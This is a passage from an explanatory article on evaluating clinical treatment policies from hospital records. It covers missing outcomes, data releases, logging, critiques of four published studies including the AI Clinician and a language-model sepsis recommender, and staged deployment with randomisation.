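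The correction depends on the next state being informative about the outcome. If the blood test were good for 55% of patients who felt well and 45% of the others, the scores would have to be 5.5 for a good result and −4.5 for a bad one. The sum would still be right on average, but the hospital would need about 26 times as many patients with missing outcomes to estimate their average outcome as precisely.

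Among patients with the same current state, treatment and outcome, the next state must also be unrelated to whether staff recorded the outcome. This fails if a nurse telephones patients who didn't answer the questionnaire and changes their medication before the blood test. It also fails if patients who skip the questionnaire skip the blood test too. Patients who die also have no next blood test. The hospital can't check these conditions from the file, because it would need the missing outcomes.

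Wei and colleagues tested the method on data from 13,943 sepsis patients, with ten four-hour steps each. They deleted 20% to 80% of the outcomes, with the chance of deletion depending on the outcome's value. The method's estimates stayed closest to the estimate from the complete data, while the other methods' errors grew as more outcomes were deleted. However, the outcome at each step was the change in an organ failure score, and the researchers list that score among the features of the patient's state, so the next state would nearly reveal a missing outcome. Recovering a patient's quality of life from later laboratory results would be much harder.

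### What a released file can still answer

Hospitals rarely release complete records to researchers. To protect privacy, they may delete fields, round times or group patients, which can make different patients look identical in the released file. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) identifies which of these differences the file must keep.

Consider two patients who each have a lactate of 3. In one it has risen from 2 since the morning, and in the other it has fallen from 5. The proposed policy gives the drug to patients whose lactate is rising and withholds it from those whose lactate is falling. Suppose that half of such patients are rising and half falling, and that clinicians gave the drug to half of each group by lottery, so there is no confounding. The hospital then releases only the latest lactate value. These two situations would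 produce exactly the same file:

| Survival | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising lactate, with the drug | 90% | 70% |
| Rising lactate, without the drug | 70% | 90% |
| Falling lactate, with the drug | 70% | 90% |
| Falling lactate, without the drug | 90% | 70% |
| In the released file, with the drug | 80% | 80% |
| In the released file, without the drug | 80% | 80% |
| Under the proposed policy | 90% | 70% |

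The policy would save ten more patients in every hundred in the first situation and lose ten more in the second. The file is compatible with survival rates from 60% to 100%. Data on a million more patients would give the researcher a more precise estimate of the 80% survival rate with and without the drug, but would not change that range.

Lee and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, a data release is enough to determine a policy's value if, and in general only if, all patients whom the release merges into one record have the same importance weight for each treatment the policy might use. In the example, the weight for the drug is 1/0.5 = 2 if lactate is rising and 0 if it is falling, so the release fails this condition.

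The condition involves the existing policy as well as the proposed one. Suppose the hospital proposes to treat everyone, regardless of the lactate trend. If clinicians gave the drug to 8% of patients with rising lactate and 2% of those with falling lactate, the weights are 12.5 and 50, and the release still fails the condition because the hospital has deleted the trend, which influenced who was treated.

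But a release can omit a great deal without harm. If neither clinicians nor the proposed policy use a patient's blood group, the hospital can delete it, even if it predicts survival, and lose only some precision. It can also be possible to compare two policies without knowing the value of either. Suppose clinicians treated half of the patients with rising lactate and half of those with falling lactate. One new policy would treat 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, and another would treat 50% and 10%. If the file omits whether lactate was rising or falling, analysts can't determine the value of either policy, but they can determine the difference between them because the second treats ten percentage points fewer patients in both groups.

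In the lactate example, the hospital can add one yes-or-no column for "rising" instead of restoring the full history. Lee and colleagues show the same thing with data from HeartSteps, a study of physical activity that recorded steps every minute. A later version of the study used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When Lee and colleagues grouped the steps into five-minute blocks, they could no longer tell whether the total was below 150 at 6.4% to 6.9% of 6,590 time points, depending on where the blocks began. With 30-minute blocks, the share was 33% to 51%. Adding back the 40-minute total resolved every case. Even with the original minute-by-minute record, using the exact time instead of rounding down to the minute changed the answer at 1.3% of the points.

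When a file has room for only a few extra categories, Lee and colleagues' algorithm can group patients by how the policies would treat them. They tested it on KuaiRec, a dataset in which almost every user's response to almost every video is known. With up to 64 categories within each original record, the algorithm narrowed the range of possible differences between policies by a median of 93%, compared with 26% to 30% when users were grouped by their general features or at random. It settled which policy was better in 57% of 144 comparisons, compared with 4% to 5% for the other two methods. A simpler grouping based on the policies' probabilities did about as well as the algorithm.

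None of these experiments used hospital records or a medical outcome. The video experiment assumed that the existing policy chose among videos with equal probability, but clinicians choose treatments with unknown probabilities that vary between patients. The theorem doesn't cover sequences of decisions, where a lost distinction could also affect how the patient's condition appears to change.

The hospital must also know which policies researchers will want to evaluate before it decides what to delete. For example, a column showing whether lactate was rising doesn't help evaluate a policy based on the trend in blood pressure. A hospital that keeps its full records can prepare a new release for each proposal, provided that staff recorded the relevant facts.

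### What to log at the time of care

Software can capture much of the following automatically, but nobody can reliably reconstruct it a year later:

- The time of the decision, separately from the time when someone typed the order. This includes decisions to wait or to withhold a treatment.
- The options the clinician considered, and any that were unavailable or ruled out, for instance because of an allergy or a shortage. Otherwise, an analyst can't distinguish a treatment that was impossible from one that clinicians rarely chose.
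- The information the clinician saw, including trends and other summaries on the screen. Each test result needs the time of the sample and the time the result arrived, because a sample taken before a decision may have produced a result only after it.
- The reason for the choice, in a few words or a short code such as "too frail", and the reason for ordering any unscheduled test.
- The treatment the patient received, with the dose and the times it started and stopped, linked to the original order. If nobody carried out the order, the log should give the reason.
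- The reason for any missing outcome, such as death, transfer, a missed appointment or a refusal to answer.
- Where a system assists, its version, its recommendation and the probability with which it made that recommendation. Zhao also asks for a record of how the system presented its advice, how long the clinician took to respond and whether they overrode it. The final treatment needs its own entry, because its probability can differ from the recommendation's. If a system recommends the drug to half of patients at random, and clinicians give it to 80% of those patients and 5% of the rest, the chance of receiving it is 42.5%.

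## Applying the checks to published clinical studies

None of the four studies below had records as complete as that. A reader can still audit each one by checking its records, the proposed change, the effective sample size, the bound and the likely confounding, and can often calculate numbers that the paper leaves out. All four studies evaluated their policies on historical data alone.

### The AI Clinician

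The best-known treatment policy learned from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and others published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers used records of tens of thousands of patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a hospital in Boston, and from a much larger database covering many hospitals. They sorted patients into 750 states and divided each stay into four-hour blocks, which introduces timing errors. The outcome was survival to 90 days.

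Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They reported that the larger database contained over 10,000 different free-text labels for a single vasopressor. Many of its hospitals had not recorded infusion pump rates, so the developers excluded those hospitals.

On average, the policy gives more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians did. To keep it close to existing practice, the developers let the algorithm choose only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. As evidence of caution, Komorowski and colleagues report that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where 5% or fewer had.

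A 5% treatment rate is workable for a single decision, but clinicians made about 14 decisions for each of these patients. Even at a rate of 50% per decision, only one stay in 16,384 would match the policy throughout.

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, tested a similar policy earlier in 2018, with 750 states and 25 combinations of doses. Only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had non-zero weights, and those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment in each state, which is the closest a policy with one treatment per state can get to existing practice, matched only 167 patients.

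If 25 patients count equally and about a fifth of them die, the 95% lower bound on survival is about 13 percentage points below the estimate. Mortality in the whole group was 21%, so the policy would have to lower it to about 8% before a sample of that size would be likely to show any benefit.

Replacing the weights with a model made the estimates narrower but not more believable. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100, and discounted by 5% per block. With 21% mortality and an average of 13 blocks, existing practice is worth about

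$$0.95^{13} \times (0.79 \times 100 - 0.21 \times 100) \approx 30$$

If nobody died, the value would be about 51. The model gave values of 50 to 70, and a value of 70 would require both no deaths and stays about half as long. A doubly robust estimate, which used the same model, also seemed to favour the learned policy. The apparent advantage disappeared when the estimate used weighting alone.

#### Choosing among 500 models

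The AI Clinician study built 500 models and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound on estimated value. That model's estimated value was higher than the clinicians'. The study used *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights, and obtained the bound by bootstrap.

Choosing the model with the highest lower bound penalizes imprecise estimates, but it can still favor a model whose estimate is high by chance. If all 500 models were exactly as good as existing practice and their errors were independent, the highest estimate would be about three standard errors too high on average, so a bound 1.645 standard errors below it would still be above the true value. Models tested on the same patients share much of their error, so the exaggeration would be smaller in practice. Testing the chosen model on the second database was the right way to correct for chance, but it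 doesn't remove confounding if clinicians in both places withhold treatment for the same unrecorded reasons.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap interval may be biased, but argue that it needs less data than exact bounds to be accurate and is safe enough for medicine. Their defence depends on a reasonable number of patients having substantial weights, and 25 out of 3,855 is too few.

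They also checked their model of how patients' conditions change by simulating 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. The model predicted 22.47% mortality, and the true figure was 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce mortality under existing practice, but it doesn't test the predictions that the claimed improvement depends on, which are for treatments that clinicians seldom chose.

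#### The policy of giving no drugs

The sharpest dispute was about a policy of giving neither fluids nor vasopressors. In a critique posted online in 2019, Jeter and others reported that this policy usually scored higher than the clinicians' own. They argued that if the method gives a high score to a policy that would plainly kill people, its score for the AI Clinician means little.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that weighting discards every patient who received a drug, so only the healthiest patients are left to evaluate the no-drug policy. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same thing. But Jeter's group had included only patients who received both drugs at some point, so none of them would have matched a strict no-drug policy. The estimate presumably relied on the patients who received the drugs least, which would produce a weaker form of the same bias.

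Komorowski and colleagues also argue that the bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score. If it did, the policy would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They add that the clinicians' policy is closer to the no-drug policy than the AI Clinician is, yet scores the lowest of the three.

This is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician is effectively a policy of giving no drugs, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's recommendations were like the rest. The matching patients in Gottesman's data had short stays, and that can happen whatever drugs a policy recommends.

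On this evidence, the AI Clinician is a source of hypotheses about fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues claim no more than that in their reply, where they call the system "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

Later work has mostly added reasons for caution. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's sepsis policy lost its apparent advantage under moderate hidden confounding, and Sun and Tang found that the ranking of time steps changed with other choices in the analysis. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examines how intensive-care clinicians respond to recommendations based on the AI Clinician, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI advice affects doctors' decisions. Such studies can show whether doctors follow the advice, but whether their patients would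 live longer if they did is a separate question. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* also cites an estimate that models of this kind could cut sepsis mortality from about 13% to about 5%. Anyone repeating that estimate should first check how many patients it effectively rests on.

### Low blood pressure in intensive care

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identifies situations where clinicians treated similar patients differently and makes recommendations only in those situations.

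The study used records from 15,653 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III in which blood pressure was low at least three times. It divided the first 72 hours of each stay into one-hour blocks and described patients with 123 variables. The treatment options were fluids, vasopressors, both, or neither, with no distinction by dose. A quarter of the stays (3,914) were set aside for testing.

To find the situations, they trained a model to predict clinicians' choices and used it to measure how similar two patients were. They marked a decision point wherever similar patients had received different treatments, then grouped these points into "decision regions". This reduced 102,844 hours of low blood pressure to 19 regions. Outside the regions, the policy follows existing practice. They also treated each continuous visit to a region as one decision, which shortened the horizon considerably.

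They learned three policies, each with a different definition of success:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 1,000 | −0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Raise blood pressure | 771 | −0.44 ± 0.03 |
| Reduce the predicted risk of death | 785 | −0.48 ± 0.03 |
| Survive 30 days | 705 | −0.30 ± 0.02 |

Every patient has a weight of 1 under existing practice, so the figure of 1,000 suggests that each calculation used 1,000 stays. The learned policies kept 71% to 79% of that, compared with less than 1% for Gottesman's sepsis policy. With so many patients contributing, one or two unusual stays can't determine the result.

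But a high effective sample size is less informative about the recommendations themselves. A patient who never enters a decision region has a weight of 1 under both policies, so they raise the effective sample size without providing any evidence about the change. The evidence for each recommendation comes from patients in one region, and a treatment could count as an option there with little more than ten patients. If ten patients received a treatment and all survived, true mortality could still be as high as 26%.

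Zhang and colleagues report the spread over five bootstrap samples but give no lower bound. If the ± figures are standard deviations, chance alone probably doesn't explain gains of 0.19 to 0.37. The values are negative, so they can't be survival rates, and readers can't convert the gains into lives saved. The team revised the method several times with clinicians' advice, and the gain for the survival policy grew from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37. If both figures come from the same test patients, those patients are no longer an independent test of the final version.

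#### Why clinicians differed

The method searches for places where the records don't explain the clinicians' choice. It can't distinguish differences in habit from differences that arose because some clinicians saw something nobody charted, so it might even select for hidden confounding.

To find out which it was, Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 patients for whom the clinician and the policy disagreed. The notes contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular choices.

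In the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, clinicians were split between treatments, while two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, and that the algorithm learned that treatment made little difference. If so, a hospital that followed the recommendation would withhold treatment from its sickest patients because earlier doctors had given up on similar ones.

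Treating a whole visit as one decision may add another bias. A visit counts as "no treatment" only if the patient received nothing throughout. Clinicians treated patients in 17% of recorded hours. At that rate, 83% of one-hour visits would count as untreated by chance alone, compared with 33% of six-hour visits. The untreated group therefore contains more patients who left the region quickly, either because they recovered or because they deteriorated. This could make treatment look better or worse, depending on which was more common.

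Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the policies are correct, and they say a promising estimate doesn't guarantee that a treatment strategy is effective or even safe. They offer a list short enough for doctors to read. One region, for example, contains patients with borderline blood pressure and otherwise reassuring measurements. Clinicians tended to give them vasopressors, while two of the policies recommend giving nothing. Doctors can judge whether that is a sensible question for a trial, which they could hardly do for a policy spread over thousands of states.

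### Stroke treatment in a Korean registry

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) set out to show how an apparent improvement can arise and then disappear. The records came from a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 large hospitals in South Korea. The main analysis used the 44,894 who arrived after a change in national guidelines in 2018 and had a disability score three months later. About 4,900 others had no three-month score, and their strokes were more severe on average.

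The policy chooses among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The study measures disability on the modified Rankin scale, from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee divided the score by 6 and reversed its sign, so a gain of 0.167 is a one-point improvement on the scale. The standard measure also included a penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery.

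The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, even though there were only two decisions. Doctors gave an anticoagulant without a statin to 2.5% of patients, and the policy recommended it far more often. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. If the two decisions contributed equally to that weight, the fitted model's probability for the doctor's choice was less than one in 30 million each time, which is too small to estimate from 45,000 patients.

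Rhee rejects weighting here because the effective sample is below 10% of the records. That threshold is a convention, and a percentage is an odd criterion, since 10% is 50 patients in a study of 500 and about 4,500 in this one. Comparing the standard error with the claimed gain is more informative. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 0.28 on Rhee's scale. With an effective sample of 93.6 patients, the standard error is about 0.029, roughly four times the improvement Rhee later estimates.

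#### Values that the algorithm gives its own policy

Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value with a separate model. Some researchers skip this step and report the values the learning algorithm calculated while choosing the policy. In about 450 training runs, those values were 5 to 131 times as high as the fitted Q-evaluation results.

An algorithm that chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value in each state tends to choose treatments whose estimates are too high by chance. Using the same estimates to calculate the policy's value counts those errors as benefits. Using a separate model for evaluation reduces the problem.

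Rhee speculates that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 would shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 if the same overestimation applied to them. The AI Clinician is among the papers criticised on this point, but Rhee's checklist lists it as using weighted importance sampling, so this correction wouldn't apply to its estimate. The estimate has other weaknesses.

#### Confounding carried by the outcome measure

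With the standard outcome measure, the estimated improvement was 0.0069 (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.014, p = 0.048). That is about 0.04 points on the disability scale, equivalent to one patient in 24 improving by one point.

Rhee suspected that the measure mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. Suppose severe strokes lead to an average score of 4 and mild ones to a score of 1, whatever the treatment. If 80% of the patients who get treatment A have mild strokes and 80% of those who get treatment B have severe ones, the average scores are 1.6 and 3.4. An evaluation that doesn't fully adjust for severity will favour A.

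To remove this effect, Rhee predicted each patient's score from 743 facts recorded independently of treatment and used the difference between the actual and predicted scores as the outcome. A patient with a severe stroke who ends at 3 when the model predicted 4 now counts as a success. In the example, both treatments have an average difference of zero. In the registry, the prediction accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, and the estimated improvement fell from 0.0069 to 0.0033, with a p-value of 0.132.

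For a fixed policy and a perfect evaluation, this step would change nothing. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition at the start, so its average, $\bar f$, is the same under both policies and cancels:

$$\big(V(\text{proposed}) - \bar f\big) - \big(V(\text{existing}) - \bar f\big) = V(\text{proposed}) - V(\text{existing})$$

If the estimate changes anyway, the original evaluation may not have adjusted properly for severity. One possible reason is that the prediction used many facts missing from the 421 that described the patient's state. But the estimate could also have changed because Rhee apparently trained a separate policy for each outcome measure, and because the new measure dropped the penalty for death and the bonus for recovery. The two intervals also overlap a good deal, so the fall from 0.0069 to 0.0033 is weak evidence by itself.

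The one-year results are more convincing because the two measures differ mainly in whether Rhee subtracts the average score or each patient's predicted score. Among 35,744 patients, the estimated improvement fell from 0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004.

Subtracting the prediction can also remove some real benefit. If patients with certain characteristics nearly always get a useful drug, a model's predictions of their outcomes will include part of the drug's effect. Rhee added known effects to artificial data and recovered about three quarters of them. Rhee's highest estimate of the loss was 27%, and correcting for it raises 0.0033 only to 0.0045.

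A standard sensitivity analysis did not detect the problem. When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration to the outcome measure, the estimated improvement rose to 0.0101, with an *E-value* of 18.37. The E-value is meant to measure how strongly a hidden factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result, and a value of 18 would normally be very reassuring. After Rhee removed the predictable part of both the disability score and the penalty, the improvement fell to 0.0025.

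Rhee concludes that E-values miss confounding that enters through the outcome measure, but the way Rhee calculated them may matter as much. The formula uses the estimate divided by its standard error, so the E-value grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the effect stays the same size. Under a different assumption about the standard error, the same result has an E-value of 302.

#### What the stroke study supports

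The p-values come from 15 cross-validation results, one for each combination of five data splits and three random starting points. These results reuse the same patients, so they aren't independent. Under a stricter test that Rhee also reports, even the first improvement of 0.0069 is not significant.

The final interval, from −0.002 to 0.007, doesn't show a benefit. A hospital also shouldn't conclude from it that the policy is nearly harmless, even though its lower end is a loss of only about 0.01 points on the disability scale. The coverage is very poor, and an average disability score is a weak check on a rare harm such as a brain haemorrhage.

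Rhee tried to avoid the confounding by using the share of each hospital's patients who received anticoagulants as an instrument. The instrument strongly predicted treatment, but 10 of 28 checks showed differences between the patients being compared, so Rhee discarded the result.

The study has one author, an employee of a medical AI company, and uses one registry. More than 80% of patients with an irregular heartbeat already received anticoagulants, as guidelines recommend, which left little room for improvement. Almost none of the recorded facts changed between the two decisions, so the problem was close to a single decision. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether such methods could help in hospitals with more varied practice. Readers can still use the study's test on other papers, by checking whether an estimated gain remains when each patient's outcome is compared with what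 that patient could have expected.

### A language model that recommends sepsis treatment

Large language models can suggest treatments in words, but a written suggestion has no stated probability, so nobody can calculate an importance weight for it. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They used data from 4,993 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, described by 20 variables in four-hour blocks, and kept 500 of the patients for testing.

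The system uses a language model with four billion parameters, trained to predict which of 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid a clinician would choose. The model can answer only with one of these combinations, so the researchers can read off the exact probability of each. The system then samples eight candidates according to these probabilities, and a separate numerical model, trained on survival, scores them. The system recommends the best candidate, giving preference to those on which the two halves of the numerical model roughly agree. Another language model then writes an explanation, which can't affect the choice.

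If F(a) is the total probability of treatment a and everything ranked below it, and F⁻(a) is the same total without a, the chance that the system recommends a is

$$\pi(a) = F(a)^8 - F^-(a)^8$$

For the top-ranked treatment, F is 1. If clinicians would choose it 10% of the time, the system chooses it 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of the time. The system can make a treatment at most eight times as likely as the language model originally predicted.

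A limit of eight per decision is less cautious than it sounds, because the test patients averaged nearly ten decisions. Pei and colleagues report that the language model spreads its predictions over about seven treatments. If those seven were equally likely and the model matched clinicians perfectly, the mean squared weight would be about 3.9 per decision. After nine decisions, the effective sample size would be less than 1/100,000 of the actual sample size.

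The reported figures agree with this calculation:

| Policy | Effective sample size out of 500 | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as estimated | 500 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Random treatment | 1.0 | −1.498 | 0.395 |
| Numerical policy similar to the AI Clinician | 1.0 | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Language model without training on clinicians' choices | 2.1 | 0.181 | 0.308 |
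| Numerical imitation of clinicians | 2.5 | −0.481 | 0.583 |
| Proposed system | 1.9 | 0.881 | 0.685 |

The scale runs from −1 for death to 1 for survival, with a small discount for time. Pei and colleagues claim a gain of 0.214 over the clinicians, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. They add that fitted Q-evaluation gives a consistent result.

If we ignore the discount, a gain of 0.214 would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where 15 in 100 died. Fitted Q-evaluation gives a gain about half as large. Both estimates are positive, but they aren't independent, because the doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions of fitted Q-evaluation.

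The numerical imitation policy copies clinicians, so its value should be close to theirs. The doubly robust method puts it at −0.481, far below the clinicians' 0.667 and low enough to imply that most patients would die. The method also gives random treatment a value below −1, which is impossible. Given these errors, its estimate of 0.881 for the proposed system deserves little trust.

The narrow interval is no more reassuring. One patient carries two thirds of the total weight at the end of treatment. The bootstrap only resamples the 500 patients in the file, so it can't show what would have happened if a different patient had carried most of the weight. It also treats the fitted models as exact. In 47% of recorded decisions, the proposed system was more than 20 times as likely or less than a twentieth as likely as clinicians to choose the recorded treatment. The researchers capped those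 ratios, and removing the cap hardly changed the estimate.

Pei and colleagues also tried the system on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. There they considered only vasopressor doses and mixed each policy with the clinicians' own until the weights were reasonably even. The estimated gain was 0.058, but the interval ran from −0.043 to 0.172, so the result doesn't establish a benefit. It is less impressive but more credible, because it concerns a change that the records could support.

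They did not measure how much hidden confounding would overturn the result, though they acknowledge that unrecorded factors may affect it. They also note the low effective sample sizes and say that their estimates are not treatment effects or changes in mortality. Low effective sample sizes are common in this field. They cite a 2024 sepsis policy from another group with an effective sample of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. When they replaced the language model with an ordinary numerical model, the estimated gain was about the same, so they don't claim that language models choose better treatments. Their contribution is a way to give a language model's recommendations exact probabilities, which lets researchers find out how little evidence the records contain about those recommendations.

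### The four cases compared

| | AI Clinician | Low blood pressure | Stroke | Language model for sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Tens of thousands of patients, two databases | 15,653 stays, one hospital | 44,894 patients, 20 hospitals | 4,993 patients, 500 of them for testing; 571 at a second hospital |
| Proposed change | Doses of two treatments every four hours | Type of treatment in 19 situations | Drug combination at two decisions | Doses of two treatments every four hours |
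| Effective sample size | 25 of 3,855 for a similar policy | 705 to 785 of 1,000 | 93.6 of 44,894 | 1.9 of 500 |
| Bound or interval | Bootstrap lower bound, used to choose among 500 models | Spread over five bootstrap samples, no lower bound | −0.002 to 0.007 after removing baseline prognosis | 0.091 to 0.300; −0.043 to 0.172 at the second hospital |
| Main concern about confounding | Patients who match the policy differ from the rest | Clinicians may have differed for unrecorded reasons | Severity of the stroke affects the outcome measure | No test of hidden factors |
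| What may be concluded | Hypotheses about fluids and vasopressors | A short list of questions for doctors and trials | No reliable evidence of benefit | A way to calculate probabilities, with no reliable evidence of benefit |

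## Moving from records to patients in steps

None of those four studies justified changing patients' treatment. A hospital in this position can still adopt any part of a proposal that its records support and collect the kind of data it lacks.

In the drug example, 10,000 records were enough to certify that treating 10% of patients would be nearly harmless, but not enough to certify the same for 50%. If the hospital moves to 10% and picks the extra patients at random, its next 10,000 records will include 1,000 treated patients instead of 500. They will contain nearly twice as much information about the drug, which will help the hospital judge a larger increase. If clinicians pick the extra patients, the new records will have the same confounding as the old ones and won't help with that decision.

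Zhao recommends moving from silent deployment to limited decision support and then to controlled evaluation, as the risk permits. The steps below follow that order but add a small randomised change before the full trial.

| Step | New evidence | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the system makes recommendations that clinicians don't see | How the system behaves on live data | Forbidden recommendations, or far more recommendations than expected |
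| Advice: clinicians see the recommendations and may refuse them | How clinicians respond, and their reasons for refusing | Refusals for reasons missing from the system's data, or acceptance without review |
| Limited randomisation: chance decides the treatment where clinicians are undecided | The treatment's effect, without confounding of the choice | Harm above a limit set in advance, or outside evidence that settles the question |
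| Controlled trial: chance assigns patients or wards to the system or to usual care | The effect of the whole system, including how staff react to it | Harm, or a result that rules out a worthwhile benefit |
| Wider use with monitoring | Rare harms and changes over time | Worse outcomes, or a marked change in patients, data or overrides |

### Silent running

Silent running exposes problems that may not appear in a cleaned-up research file. For example, a policy might depend on a lactate result that usually arrives after the doctor has decided. The hospital also gets records made after it settled on the policy, and staff can log decision times and reasons from the start.

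Since every patient gets a recommendation, the hospital can rule out dangerous recommendations fairly quickly. If the system handles 3,000 patients and never proposes the drug for someone with a known allergy, the true rate of such errors is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that a side effect is equally rare would take 60,000 eligible patients under present practice, because only 5% of them get the drug.

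The hospital can also check how often the system recommends the drug. A policy that would have recommended it for 10% of past patients should recommend it for roughly 8% to 12% of the next 1,000. If the figure is 16%, something about the patients or the data has changed, and the hospital should find out what before going further.

A policy's estimated advantage can shrink in new patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an insulin policy trained on 5,228 patients. Its estimated reward exceeded the clinicians' by 1.29 points in 920 internal test patients, but by only 0.39 points in 649 external validation patients. Silent running would let a hospital repeat this comparison on its own current patients. But if the system recommends the drug and the clinician withholds it, the hospital still learns only how the patient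 did without the drug.

#### Asking clinicians about treatments they did not give

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes asking clinicians what they think would have happened under a different treatment, and using their answers as extra data where coverage is poor.

Adding the answers to the file as if they were new patients causes bias. Suppose a file contains two untreated patients, one who survived and one who died. A clinician judges that the survivor would also have survived with the drug, and nobody gives an opinion on the other. If the analyst adds this answer as a third patient, survival appears to be two in three instead of one in two. Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each real patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the judged ones, so the patient still counts once. With equal shares and a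 single decision, a patient contributes

$$\pi(a\mid s)\,r + \sum_{\tilde a \ne a}\pi(\tilde a\mid s)\,g_{\tilde a}$$

where r is the outcome after the recorded treatment a, and g is the judged outcome under each alternative ã.

They tested the method on 50 datasets, each with 1,000 patients from a sepsis simulator. The outcome scale ran from −1 to 1.

| Judgements used | Typical error in a policy's value | Policies correctly classed as better or worse than the existing one | Worse policies classed as better |
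|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 76.5% | 33.7% |
| Perfect, but added as extra patients | 0.128 | 50.0% | 11.6% |
| Perfect, and weighted properly | 0.013 | 95.7% | 4.5% |
| Weighted properly, but assuming later care follows the existing policy | 0.070 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 0.028 | 90.1% | 4.2% |

The last two rows are more realistic because a clinician can more easily predict what would happen if colleagues handled the rest of a stay as usual than if they followed an unfamiliar policy. The method also performed well when the judgements were noisy. However, a computer generated all the judgements, so the experiment doesn't show whether real clinicians can make such predictions accurately.

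The average effective sample size rose from 77 to 994, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the drug example, a judgement on every patient would raise the effective sample size to 10,000 for any proposal, but for the proposal to treat everyone, 9,500 of those outcomes would be opinions. If clinicians overestimated survival with the drug by two percentage points, the estimate would be 1.9 points too high, and asking about more patients wouldn't correct it. Clinicians may also repeat the beliefs that shaped the records. In the frailty example, they expected frail patients to do badly on a drug that had no effect.

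*CANDOR* (Mandyam and Tang, 2024) found that imperfect judgements can make an estimate worse than using none, and proposes doubly robust methods that tolerate errors better. The judgements can also come from a language model. *APRIL* (Mandyam, 2025) reports that this improved estimates in most cases, though further judgements eventually stopped helping.

Collecting human judgements also takes a lot of work. For a policy with 25 treatments and 13 decisions per patient, a complete set for 1,000 patients would require 312,000 judgements. Tang and Wiens recommend the method only for policies that have already passed every check on historical data. The method seems best suited to choosing which of those policies to test next.

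### Advice that clinicians may refuse

Once clinicians see the recommendations, the policy in use combines the system's advice with their responses to it. If the hospital proposes raising use from 5% to 50%, and clinicians accept 40% of the additional recommendations, actual use rises to 23%. The hospital then needs to evaluate the 23% policy, including which patients clinicians chose, even if it certified the 50% policy.

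Refusals can reveal what the records lack. If clinicians keep entering "too frail" as the reason, the hospital has found a confounder. A very high acceptance rate is harder to interpret. Zhao warns of automation bias, where people follow a machine's advice too readily, and of alert fatigue, where they stop paying attention to it. As a check, a second clinician who has not seen the advice can review a sample of the accepted cases.

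The hospital shouldn't compare patients whose clinicians accepted the advice with those whose clinicians refused it. Suppose the system recommends the useless drug from the frailty example to all 10,000 patients, half of them frail. Clinicians accept for 20% of the frail patients and 80% of the others:

| | Frail | Not frail | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 1,000 | 4,000 | 700 of 5,000 (14%) |
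| Advice refused | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 of 5,000 (26%) |

Mortality is 12 percentage points lower where clinicians accepted the advice, even though the drug does nothing. A fair comparison would require showing the advice for a random half of patients and comparing everyone in that half with everyone in the other. But if showing the advice raises use of the drug by 18 points and the drug lowers mortality by two points, overall mortality falls by only 0.36 points, and detecting that would take about 305,000 patients.

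### Letting chance decide where clinicians are undecided

Randomising the drug itself is far more efficient. If chance gives it to half of a group of patients, the variance bracket 1/p + 1/(1 − p) falls from 21.05 to 4, and the number of patients needed to prove a two-point benefit is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.16 \times 4}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}900$$

When only 5% of patients get the drug, as now, the same power and error rate require 52,000 patients, and in real records even that many would not remove the confounding. Assigning the drug by coin toss makes frail patients as likely as others to get it, whether or not anyone records their frailty.

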